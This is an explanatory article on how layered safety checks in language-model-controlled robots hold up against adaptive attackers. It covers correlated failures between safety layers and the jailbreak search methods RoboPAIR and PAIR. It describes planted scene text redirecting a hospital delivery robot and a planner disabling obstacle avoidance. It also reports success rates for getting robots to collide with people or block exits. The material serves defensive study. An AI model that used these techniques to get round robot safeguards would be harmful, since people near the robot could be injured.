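# Adaptive attacks on the layered safety checks of language-model-controlled robots

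## What are the safety layers of a language-model-controlled robot, and what makes an attack adaptive?

A language-model-controlled robot uses a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to turn an instruction in ordinary language and a description of the surroundings into a sequence of robot actions. In this role, the model is called the planner. Early systems gave the planner a fixed library of skills (go to a place, grab an object) and let it choose which to use and in what order. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists PaLM-SayCan and Code as Policies, both from 2022, among its representative examples of these systems.

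Like chatbots, robots controlled by language models can be jailbroken. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an instruction written to get the model to comply anyway. A jailbroken robot acts by moving, and whether a movement does harm depends on the surroundings, so a list of forbidden requests will not separate safe movements from harmful ones. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

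Designers therefore put several checks between the instruction and the motors. A safety layer is any check on that path that can stop or change a harmful action. Designers hope that when one layer fails, another will catch the error. Whether this works against an attacker who studies the layers and adjusts to them depends a good deal on what each layer takes as input.

### One delivery, layer by layer

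*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks it to carry a medicine package from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but it may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver to another station. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The notice might be genuine, out of date or planted.

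The operator's instruction first reaches an input filter, which reads it before the planner does and can reject it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, whose input filter accepts, rejects or defers a command before planning starts; a separate check then monitors the plan. An input filter can stop an order to ram a patient, but it cannot check what the robot will meet in the corridor, so it rightly passes the medicine order.

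The planner reads the instruction, a list of the robot's functions, and a description of the scene. It is also a safety layer, because the model may refuse a request. But refusal depends on the model recognising that the request is harmful, and nothing in the delivery looks harmful. The planner also receives the operator's words and the notice on the wall as text in the same context. In Chepuri and Srivastava's scenario, it treats the notice as a change of mission and writes a new plan that ends at Station 103.

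The description of the scene comes from the world model, the robot's stored account of its surroundings, which perception builds and updates. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests RoboGuard, a plan-checking system in which the world model is a graph. The nodes are objects and the regions that the robot can cross. The edges show which paths are passable and from which places the robot can reach each object. The world model doesn't block any actions itself, but other layers treat its contents as true.

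One of the safety layers is the plan checker, which approves, repairs or rejects the proposed actions. RoboGuard's checker works in two stages. First, a language model applies a few general rules (Ravichandran and colleagues used three: respect privacy, harm nobody, avoid hazardous areas) to the current world model. This produces constraints in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must or must never happen during a plan. Then a conventional algorithm checks the plan against the constraints, action by action. If the plan complies, the algorithm passes it on; if not, it substitutes behaviour that does comply.

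Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always yields a plan that satisfies the constraints, but the proof does not cover the first stage. If the language model leaves out a constraint, or the world model lacks the object that would have prompted one, a dangerous plan passes and the theorem still holds. A trial on a real robot showed this dependence on the first stage, though without harm. The attackers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map held no person at first, so RoboGuard produced no constraint and let the robot explore. Once perception had added a person to the map, RoboGuard produced the prohibition and enforced it, which worked because the map was updated correctly and in time.

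A plan checker with those three rules would probably allow the trip to Station 103, because the route is clear and nobody gets hurt. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a plan can be physically safe but unauthorised. They propose a second gate that compares each action with a mission the operator has cryptographically signed, which prevents text from a camera from changing the destination while still letting the robot use it as a description of the world.

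The last layer is the low-level controller, which turns approved actions into motor commands and reads joint positions, forces and distances. It can prevent a collision or cap the force of a grip. Kim and colleagues distinguish an "action gate" at this level from a "decision gate" on plans, and argue that neither can replace the other. A physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given context, and a check on plans cannot guarantee physical safety during execution. In the hospital example, the controller would not stop the robot from carrying the package to the wrong station. The controller's protection also depends on the layers above being unable to switch it off. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* that the language model controlling the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, could call a function that disabled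 obstacle avoidance.

### Which layers share an input

The input filter and the planner read the same instruction. If a designer also gives it to the plan checker as background, and the checker is a language model, the same text reaches three models. RoboGuard's designers deliberately avoided this by withholding the user's prompt from the checker's language model.

The planner and the checker do, however, use the same world model. Ravichandran and colleagues list this first among their system's limitations. They write that a severely compromised world model would cause safety failures, and that preventing these requires safeguards on perception. In their experiments, the planner and the checker also both ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Some of the checker's misses involved nuanced meanings, in scenes where it had to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon, and the planner could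 in principle miss the same things.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, recommends that designers pair any rule-based check with validation of the world state to which the rules apply. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), systems built on large models already have a hierarchy of components, but their makers rarely state how the safety properties of one level should combine with those of the next.

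The hospital robot's safety layers get their information mainly from the operator's words and the cameras. The low-level controller is a partial exception because it can use a force sensor in the gripper or a laser rangefinder, and a misleading camera image need not affect their readings. But these sensors measure contact and distance, so they can't check whether the package is going to the right nurse.

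### Robots with no plan to read

All of this assumes a modular robot whose parts pass a written plan between them. A vision-language-action model is a single network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Kim and colleagues describe it as combining perception, the linking of words to things, and control in one policy. Such a model may produce no readable plan, in which case a checker that looks for an action like "go to Station 103" would have nothing to examine. The only remaining checks would be a filter on the instruction and a physical filter on the movements.

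Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is the model card for a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself and outputs "robot actions as numerical values". The card recommends surrounding the model with a separate reasoning model for what it calls semantic safety, low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The company's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, compares the whole arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, none of which is a perfect barrier.

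The reasoning model in the July 2026 release is Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it plans the task and then hands execution to a vision-language-action model or a navigation interface. This restores a step that a checker can read. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announces a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls. The same model also watches for people. Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid when somebody came near and resumed once the area was clear. One model, using one set of video feeds, therefore plans the work, checks the plan and triggers a stop, and the lower layers are there partly in case it makes a mistake.

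Google DeepMind cautions on its safety page that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", though the page's examples come from the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5. In the reasoning model's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare, which would rule out the medicine delivery.

### What an attacker controls and what an attacker sees

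A malicious user controls the instruction. This is the attacker in most work on jailbreaks, and the input filter and the model's refusals exist largely to stop them. An outsider controls only the scene, for example by putting up a notice on a wall or placing an adversarial patch or object, meaning a printed pattern or physical item made to cause an error in a vision model. The operator in that case is honest, so the input filter finds nothing to reject in the instruction. Some attackers control both the instruction and the scene, such as a user who arranges the room and then gives an innocent-sounding order.

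Defences differ in which of these people they guard against. Keeping the user's prompt away from the plan checker works well against a malicious user but does nothing about a doctored scene. Chepuri and Srivastava's signed missions are instead aimed at untrusted text, speech and documents, and their formal guarantees exclude a malicious operator who holds a valid key. The guarantees also exclude attacks beneath the component that estimates the robot's state, so they don't cover a robot that mistakes one room for another.

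Researchers separately classify attacks by how much of the system the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can see all of its internals, a grey-box attacker can see some of them, and a black-box attacker can see none and learns only from how the system responds. Robey and colleagues tested one robot at each level. The white-box target was Dolphins, an open-source driving model from NVIDIA whose weights anyone can inspect. The grey-box target was the Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner. The attacker knew the architecture and the planner's standing instructions but could not adjust the sensors or bypass the robot's interface. The black-box target was the Go2, which accepted only voice commands.

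These labels should specify which parts of the system the attacker can access, since an attacker with a planner's full weights may still know nothing about the plan checker behind it. In Robey and colleagues' work, white-box refers to access to the model that drives the robot. In Ravichandran and colleagues' work, a white-box attacker sees both the world model and the checker's constraints, while a grey-box attacker sees only one of them. Chepuri and Srivastava's white-box attacker knows the complete policy, the order of the gates and the reason for each rejection, but never has the signing keys.

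In their survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) judge white-box attacks the most potent for finding worst cases but the least practical, since they usually require an insider or a leak. Black-box attacks are the most common and need much trial and error. Grey-box attackers, who work from public interfaces or reverse engineering, fall between the two, and the survey considers them realistic and dangerous. An outsider in a hospital corridor could well be a grey-box attacker who knows the product's documentation well but controls only a sheet of paper.

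### Static, adaptive and joint attacks

An attacker plans a static attack in advance, without regard to the particular defence. An adaptive attack starts from knowledge of the defence or changes in response to what the defence does. For example, posting a notice that once fooled a different robot is a static attack, but it becomes adaptive if the attacker watches where the delivery robot goes and rewrites the notice accordingly.

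Whether an attack is adaptive depends on whether it was developed against the defence it targets, so the same tool can produce both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that revises its jailbreaks over several rounds, and contrast it with static templates. Ravichandran and colleagues later ran RoboPAIR against a planner with no guardrail, used the finished prompts on the guarded robot, and classed that attack as non-adaptive. They called the attack adaptive only when RoboPAIR ran against the guarded robot itself. Their usage is stricter and more useful for judging a defence, because even a clever attack developed without the plan checker gives little evidence of how well the checker will withstand attack.

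A joint attack gets past every safety layer in the same attempt. Beating the input filter in one trial and the plan checker in another does not count as one, and multiplying the two success rates gives the joint rate only if the layers fail independently. The hospital notice comes close to a joint attack on an ordinary safety stack because the action it calls for is physically harmless, so none of the layers described above has a reason to block it. An attack that has to end in an injury does give layers a reason to block it, so it must hide the danger from each of them.

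### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The definition of an attempt varies, though less than the definition of success. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, a RoboPAIR attempt could include up to ten rounds of revision, of which only the best-scoring round counted, while a direct-request attempt was a single prompt.

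| Study | Target | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Dolphins driving model | A written plan that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed it |
| Robey and colleagues | Jackal wheeled robot | The robot executes actions that bring about the harmful behaviour |
| Robey and colleagues | Go2 robot dog | The requested action physically takes place |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Planner behind RoboGuard, mostly on simulated maps | A jailbreak produces unsafe behaviour despite the guardrail |
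| Chepuri and Srivastava | Planner with a safety gate | An executable plan that the gate accepts and the signed mission does not allow |

A harmful text plan is the weakest of these results. Huang and colleagues note that jailbreaks carried over from chatbots often fail on robots because the plan contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. An attack success rate that counts harmful text therefore overstates what the robot would have done. Where success is measured matters as much in a layered system. In Chepuri and Srivastava's preliminary trials, the planners followed an injected change of mission in 109 of 240 cases (45%), but the authorisation gate then rejected all 109.

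Some attacks aim only at making the robot fail its task, for example by keeping it stopped with false warnings. Task failure is hard to count as attack success because robots also fail without an attacker. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that two phrasings of the same harmless request, to pick up a red ball from a table, can lead a robot to behave differently. A task-failure rate under attack therefore needs to be compared with the same robot's rate without an attack. The rate also doesn't distinguish a robot that halts in the corridor, which may be a safety layer doing its job, from one that delivers the medicine to the wrong patient. Chepuri and Srivastava propose measuring physical safety, authorisation and task completion separately, because otherwise a defence can look secure merely by stopping the robot.

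## Why do failure rates measured on random faults mislead when an attacker is searching?

Suppose a robot has three safety layers, and each misses 1% of hazardous inputs in tests. An input is everything the robot receives on one occasion, including the scene and the instruction, and it is hazardous if the robot will do harm unless a layer steps in. If the layers fail independently, all three miss a given hazardous input with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This is the independence estimate, and it makes the three layers together look very reliable even though each is mediocre.

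Engineers have a practical reason to assume that layers fail independently, because measuring the joint failure rate directly takes an enormous number of tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on redundant software, calculate how many tests are needed for a safety system that responds to occasional demands. To be 99% confident that the system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, testers must see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in ten thousand they need about 46,000, and by the same rule one in a million would take about 4.6 million. But a few thousand tests will measure a single layer's 1% miss rate reasonably well, and multiplying three such rates requires no further tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,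 object that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

### The term that multiplication leaves out

The probability that layer i misses input x, written θᵢ(x), varies a lot between inputs. A layer may almost never miss an order to drive into a person, but quite often miss an order whose danger depends on what is in a mug. For a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same input, θᵢ(x) is either 0 or 1, while for a language model whose answers vary from run to run, it can be anything in between. The layer's overall miss rate, E[θᵢ], is the average of θᵢ(x) over all hazardous inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs.

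Now take two layers and assume that, once x is fixed, a miss by one gives no information about whether the other will miss. Both then miss x with probability θ₁(x)θ₂(x), and both miss a randomly drawn input with probability E[θ₁θ₂], the average of that product. The covariance of θ₁ and θ₂ is the average product of their deviations from their own averages:

Cov(θ₁, θ₂) = E[(θ₁ − E[θ₁])(θ₂ − E[θ₂])]

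Multiplying out the right-hand side gives E[θ₁θ₂] − E[θ₁]E[θ₂], so

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The product E[θ₁]E[θ₂] is the joint failure rate estimated by assuming independence, and the covariance is the error in that estimate. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other, and negative when each layer tends to be strong where the other is weak. When it is positive, two layers can be independent on every input and still fail together much more often than the estimate predicts. This happens because a miss by the first layer is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a miss by the second more likely.

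The assumption about a fixed x can easily fail in a robot. If the camera misses a person in one frame out of fifty, at random, and the planner and the plan checker both read a world model built from that frame, their misses are correlated even when the room and the order stay the same. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the covariance formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, which watch a network for hostile activity. It handles shared conditions, such as the amount of traffic, by including them in the description of x. For the robot, x would have to include the contents of the world model. The formula leaves out part of the dependence if x omits a common influence.

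### When a third layer adds almost nothing

Suppose that 1% of hazardous inputs are hard, and that each of the three layers misses hard inputs 90% of the time. The hard inputs alone then account for 0.9 percentage points of each layer's miss rate. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each layer can miss only about 0.1% of the remaining inputs. All three layers miss a randomly drawn input with probability

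0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.00101³ ≈ 0.0073

or 0.73%, which is 1 in 137. The independence estimate of one in a million is too low by a factor of about 7,300, and nobody has attacked the robot yet.

One layer lets through 1% of hazardous inputs, two let through 0.81%, and three let through 0.73%. The second and third layers stop few of the remaining inputs because nine in ten of those that pass the first layer are hard, and a hard input has a 90% chance of passing each further layer. Testing each layer separately would show a 1% failure rate for all three, but not that they tend to miss the same inputs.

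Testing each layer separately doesn't reveal whether the layers share a blind spot. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of random inputs overall, and each has its own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap. Both layers then miss the same input about once in 52,000 random inputs, which is better than the one in 10,000 that independence predicts. If they shared the same hard inputs, both would miss about one in 123. That joint miss rate is more than 400 times higher, although each layer's own miss rate is still 1%.

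An attacker who can find the hard inputs succeeds on about 73% of them, far more than 1 in 137, because each hard input passes all three layers with probability 0.9³.

### Independently written programs that failed together

The 90% in this example is made up, and checks built by different people might not share many blind spots. Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

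Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

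Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input, and in two cases eight did. The test statistic for independence was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject it. Calculating backwards from that statistic gives only about 126 cases in which at least two programs would have failed together if failures were independent, a tenth of the number observed.

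Some of the shared faults were ordinary mistakes. The specification asked whether three points lie on a straight line, and programmers can check this from the angle the points form. More than one programmer accounted for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute it to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults appeared across both universities, so shared teachers do not explain them.

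Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications and that N-version programming could still be worth using. Some of its proponents criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Redundancy did help. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, voting systems made from three of the programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

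Language models now write code cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment again with producing many versions from one specification. Whether safety layers built on language models fail together, as the students' programs did, has to be tested separately. But two copies of one model, as in the RoboGuard experiments, are probably less diverse than 27 students.

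### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already offered a general explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a population of programmers and let θ(x) be the share whose programs would fail on input x. In this model, a project that commissions several programs independently draws at random from the population. They proved that the programs fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

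They illustrate the point with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it, each lands tails half the time. But the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, whereas independence would give 0.25. The coins don't influence each other, so the excess comes entirely from the variation between conditions. A low failure rate is therefore not a sign of independence.

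The excess can be large even when no input is especially hard. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which the average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A designer would need 17 programs to get the failure rate of a majority-voting system below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no field data on how difficulty varies, so they used a hypothetical distribution that they considered reasonable.

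In their model every program comes from the same population, so θ₁ and θ₂ are the same function and the covariance becomes a variance. A variance is never negative, so programs produced this way can at best match the independence estimate. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model by letting the programs come from different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between these functions can be positive or negative. Littlewood and Miller computed a positive correlation from the data of Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, which the 2001 review calls a rather contrived case.

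A robot's safety layers fit Littlewood and Miller's model better than Eckhardt and Lee's, because a language model that reads instructions and an algorithm that checks a plan against formal constraints are built by very different methods. That difference gives reason to hope for a small covariance but does not show that it is small. The 2001 review likewise concludes that engineers have to measure the dependence between software versions and cannot assume it.

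### From the average to the maximum

All of these rates are averages over inputs that arrive by some process that has nothing to do with whether the layers will miss them. An attacker chooses x. Let R(B) be the set of inputs that an attacker with budget B can find and deliver, where the budget covers money, time, access and the number of attempts. The average over x then gives way to

max θ₁(x)θ₂(x)θ₃(x), taken over all x in R(B)

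The frequency of x in ordinary use no longer enters the calculation. The maximum is a worst case for a single attempt, since a real attacker may use a less effective input than the best one available. It also depends on the attacker, since a malicious user and an outsider can reach different inputs, and only blind spots the attacker can reach count.

The average miss rate can be far below the maximum. Suppose the hard inputs in the worked example made up one in a million inputs instead of 1%, while each layer still missed 90% of the hard inputs and 1% of inputs overall. The joint miss rate on random inputs would fall to about 1.7 in a million, close to the independence estimate. A team that tried 100,000 random hazardous inputs would have roughly a 10% chance of meeting even one hard input, but an attacker who knew where the hard inputs were would still succeed 73% of the time. In general,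 a blind spot that accounts for a share ε of random inputs can add at most ε to the average miss rate, however badly the layers do there, but one input within it that the attacker can reach is enough to set the maximum.

Measured failure rates can also mislead without an attacker, when a system moves to a new setting. According to the 2001 review, a program's reliability always depends on its environment, so testers cannot measure it in one environment and use the result to predict it in another. An attacker deliberately creates a new environment. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million test cases corresponded to about twenty years of service, because a radar rarely encounters the unusual events those cases represented. An attacker who can produce such events at will does not have to wait for them to occur in normal service.

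### Why the beta factor does not carry over

Safety engineers have a standard correction for shared causes of failure, called the beta factor, which they use with IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also makes its redundant partners fail. If two channels each fail on 1% of demands and beta is 10%, common-cause failures alone give a joint failure rate of 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if the channels failed independently. City St George's, a London university, describes the hardware literature on common-mode faults and beta factors as huge. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the difficulty models to such failures.

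A beta factor taken from fault records is much better than an assumption of independence, but it is still a ratio of two averages from ordinary operation. The other two layers share about 73% of any one layer's misses in the example with 1% of hard inputs, but only about 0.017% in the example with one hard input in a million. An engineer relying on fault records would judge the first robot badly exposed to common causes and the second hardly exposed, but an attacker who holds a hard input has the same 73% chance of success against either.

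The records also come from a time when nobody was looking for the shared fault, or nobody had found it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once intruders discover a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. An input that used to occur once in a million cases can then suddenly become the most common one.

As a partial remedy, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack. If P(C) is the probability that the next attack falls in category C, and each detector's miss rate is roughly constant within a category, then the joint miss rate is the sum over categories of P(C) times the two detectors' miss rates in C. When attackers switch categories, the analyst can change the weights P(C) without repeating the tests. For a robot, the categories might be indirect wording, misleading text in the scene, and misperceived objects.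 But the method still averages within each category, and an attacker can search there too, so even the joint miss rate for the worst category may understate how often a patient attacker would succeed.

### What the search costs

An attacker cannot use a hard input without finding it, so a defender also needs to know how long the search takes. The defender cannot work this out from the layers' miss rates alone.

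In the earlier example, three independent layers each let through 1% of the attacker's tries. If the attacker has to pass all three at once and learns nothing from a failure, each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so an attack takes 1,000,000 tries on average. If the attacker can instead work on each layer separately, each takes about 100 tries, for a total of about 300 when the three solutions combine into one working attack.

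| What the attacker faces | Expected number of tries |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, all passed blindly in one try | 1,000,000 |
| Three independent layers, solved separately, with solutions that combine | 300 |
| A shared blind spot covering 1% of hazardous inputs, tried at random | 137 |
| The same blind spot, with its location known | 1.4 |

Adding a layer multiplies the work of the blind search but only adds to the work of the separate search. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise the first from a million to a hundred million and the second from 300 to 400.

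The attacker can succeed in 300 tries only if they can tell when an attempt has passed a given layer. The system's responses may reveal this, or the attacker may have a copy of the layer to practise on. Whatever gets past the input filter must also still work when combined in one input with whatever gets past the plan checker, and the combined attack must still do harm.

This second condition often fails, because the layers of a robot depend on one another. An instruction vague enough to pass the input filter may be too vague to make the planner produce a harmful plan. The attacker can influence the plan only through the planner, so even if some plan would pass the plan checker, the planner may never produce it. A plan mild enough to pass the checker may also be harmless. In such cases, a change that gets the attack past one layer stops it from getting past another. The number of attempts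 needed then rises from 300 towards the number for a blind search, and there may be no attack that works. An attacker can most easily combine ways past the individual layers when the layers respond to separate parts of the input and the attacker controls all of those parts.

Littlewood and Strigini give a real case in which the effort an attacker needs depends on the type of attack. The Internet's domain name system relies on 13 root servers, any one of which can keep the service going. If an attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server, breaking into all of them takes 13 times the work of breaking into one. If the servers share a software defect that opens a back door, breaking into all of them takes almost no extra work. An attacker may also be able to break into one server and use it to subtly corrupt the whole set, in which case the extra servers give the attacker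 more places to start. A robot's world model is somewhat like this last case, since corrupting it misleads both the planner and the plan checker.

### Effort in place of time

Although some security specialists have concluded that probability doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, Littlewood and Strigini argue that it does. In their view, "deliberate" describes how a breach comes about, but whether and when one will happen remains uncertain. The system's owner does not know who will attack it or what they will try, and the attacker does not know all of its weaknesses. Engineers once made much the same objection about software failures, which they considered too "systematic" for probability because a program that fails on an input will fail on it again. Those failures are still uncertain because nobody can say when that input will next arrive.

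Engineers have to measure failure on a different scale when an attacker is searching. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes replacing time with the attacker's effort. Reliability engineers ask how long a system will run before it fails. The corresponding security questions would be how much effort an attacker will spend before the next breach, and how likely the system is to withstand an attack of a given size. Effort includes money, skill and practice on a different system as well as hours of work. It also includes bribes, whose effect depends on the size of the offer rather than its duration.

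With the same 1% miss rate for each of three independent layers, an attacker with 1,000 tries has about a 0.1% chance of success if all three layers must fail at once, and about a 99.7% chance if the layers can be solved one by one. An attack success rate reported with a limit on attempts, like RoboPAIR's ten rounds of revision, is already a crude measurement of how success depends on effort, because it gives one point on that curve.

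The 1993 paper describes its own proposal as somewhat tentative, and effort has proved awkward to work with. To estimate the risk per year, an owner needs to know how much effort a breach takes and how much effort attackers will spend in a year. The second is harder to find out and varies between settings. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and the attacker's reward for it. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini) later brought adversary effort into the design of redundancy for computers built into other machines.

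### What diversity can still do

Diverse layers can be worth having if they are judged by the effort an attack takes, even though they will never reach a failure rate of one in a million. In the earlier example of two layers, separate blind spots lower the attacker's best success rate as well as the average. The attacker's best single input is then one that one layer misses 90% of the time and the other misses about 0.1% of the time, so it gets past both about once in 1,100 tries. If the layers share a blind spot, the best input gets past both 81% of the time.

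Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways of seeking diversity. In separation, designers keep the redundant parts away from common causes of failure, for example by using teams that do not talk to each other, and the best result to expect is that the parts fail independently. In forced diversity, designers require different methods, which at least makes it possible to do better than independence. In tailored diversity, they make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. This requires knowing in some detail what each layer misses, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software developers rarely attempt it against design faults. They are more hopeful about intrusion detectors, because a designer can look at the cues each detector uses and guess which attacks it will miss.

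The same reasoning can be applied to robots. A plan checker that relies on the cameras has less in common with a low-level controller that reads a laser rangefinder than with a second language model that reads the same map. But using different sensors doesn't guarantee that checks will fail independently either. Littlewood and colleagues warned in a 2001 review that different sensors or principles of operation reduce the correlation between physical failures, but not between mistakes in the design of the processing behind them.

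Diversity can also conflict with the quality of the individual layers. Littlewood and Strigini show that two weaker detectors with different weaknesses may do better together than the two with the lowest miss rates, which may miss the same attacks. But the more diverse pair may do worse if its more unusual detector misses most attacks. Every extra layer also adds cost. In a robot where any layer can stop an action, adding one will not make a joint miss more likely if the others stay the same, but its false alarms may stop the robot more often.

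Testing can itself reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models programs that improve through debugging and finds that each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may become less different from one another. Knight and Leveson had similarly suspected that the faults left after testing are disproportionately those that many programmers share. If developers patch every layer of a robot against the same known attacks, each layer's measured miss rate will fall, but a growing share of the remaining misses may be common to the layers. An attacker who adapts to the defence looks for these shared misses.

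## How do jailbreaks turn a robot's planner towards harmful actions?

A malicious user has to get past the planner's own refusals, and a lightly protected robot may have few other safeguards. Counting refusal as a safety layer requires knowing how often it fails under deliberate attack. Two groups first measured this in 2024. Robey and colleagues used RoboPAIR to search for prompts that worked. In *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) let the attacker only talk to the robot as an ordinary user would, with no search for prompts.

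### Why chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots

RoboPAIR adapts PAIR, an automated attack on chatbots. In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, writes a prompt for another, the target. A third model, the judge, scores the target's response from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The attacker then uses its prompt, the response and the score to write a new prompt. The loop ends when the score reaches a set threshold or after a fixed number of rounds.

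Robey and colleagues found that PAIR's prompts tend to fail on robots for two reasons. Many elicit information, such as a story or a tutorial, which doesn't make the robot move. Others produce code, but it calls functions that the robot doesn't have or specifies movements that are impossible in the robot's surroundings.

Zhang and colleagues tried 100 existing chatbot jailbreaks, in five styles, on a planner of their own. Plain malicious requests led to malicious actions 25% of the time. With the jailbreaks, the rate fell to between 1% and 14%, depending on the style. They argue that the jailbreaks conflict with the standing instructions that make the model a robot controller. The model may agree to the malicious request in words, but it stops acting as a robot.

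A robot's resistance to a collection of chatbot jailbreaks does not show that its refusals are strong. The attacks may have failed because they were written for chatbots rather than robots.

### How RoboPAIR searches

Robey and colleagues made two changes to PAIR. They gave the attacker and the judge information about the robot, including the functions it can call, and told the judge to consider whether the response contains code. They also added a fourth model, the syntax checker, which scores from 1 to 10 whether the robot could run the code. The loop stops before its tenth round only if the judge's score and the syntax checker's score both reach their thresholds, which the researchers set at the maximum of 10 in their experiments.

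The attacker therefore searches for a prompt that produces a response that is both harmful and executable. These conditions can conflict, because a fictional framing that gets past a refusal may also produce fiction instead of code. Feedback on both scores lets the attacker correct one problem while still tracking the other.

GPT-4 served as the attacker, the judge and the syntax checker, and the target was the model that controlled the robot. Two human experts also assessed every jailbreak. The prompts are in ordinary language, so an attacker can speak them to a robot that takes only spoken commands. A string of random characters would be hard to read aloud.

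RoboPAIR's loop does not include an input filter or a plan checker, so its original results cover only the planner's refusals. Running the loop against a robot with these safeguards is a separate and harder test.

### Three robots and 35 trials each

The three targets were Dolphins (white-box), the Jackal (grey-box) and the Go2 (black-box). For Dolphins, Robey and colleagues chose seven short traffic videos and a dangerous manoeuvre for each, such as hitting a bus or running a red light. For both the Jackal and the Go2, they used a different list of seven actions, which included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone, secretly watching people and colliding with a person. They ran each attack five times per action, or 35 times per robot.

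| Attack (successes out of 35) | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| Fixed in-context attack | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

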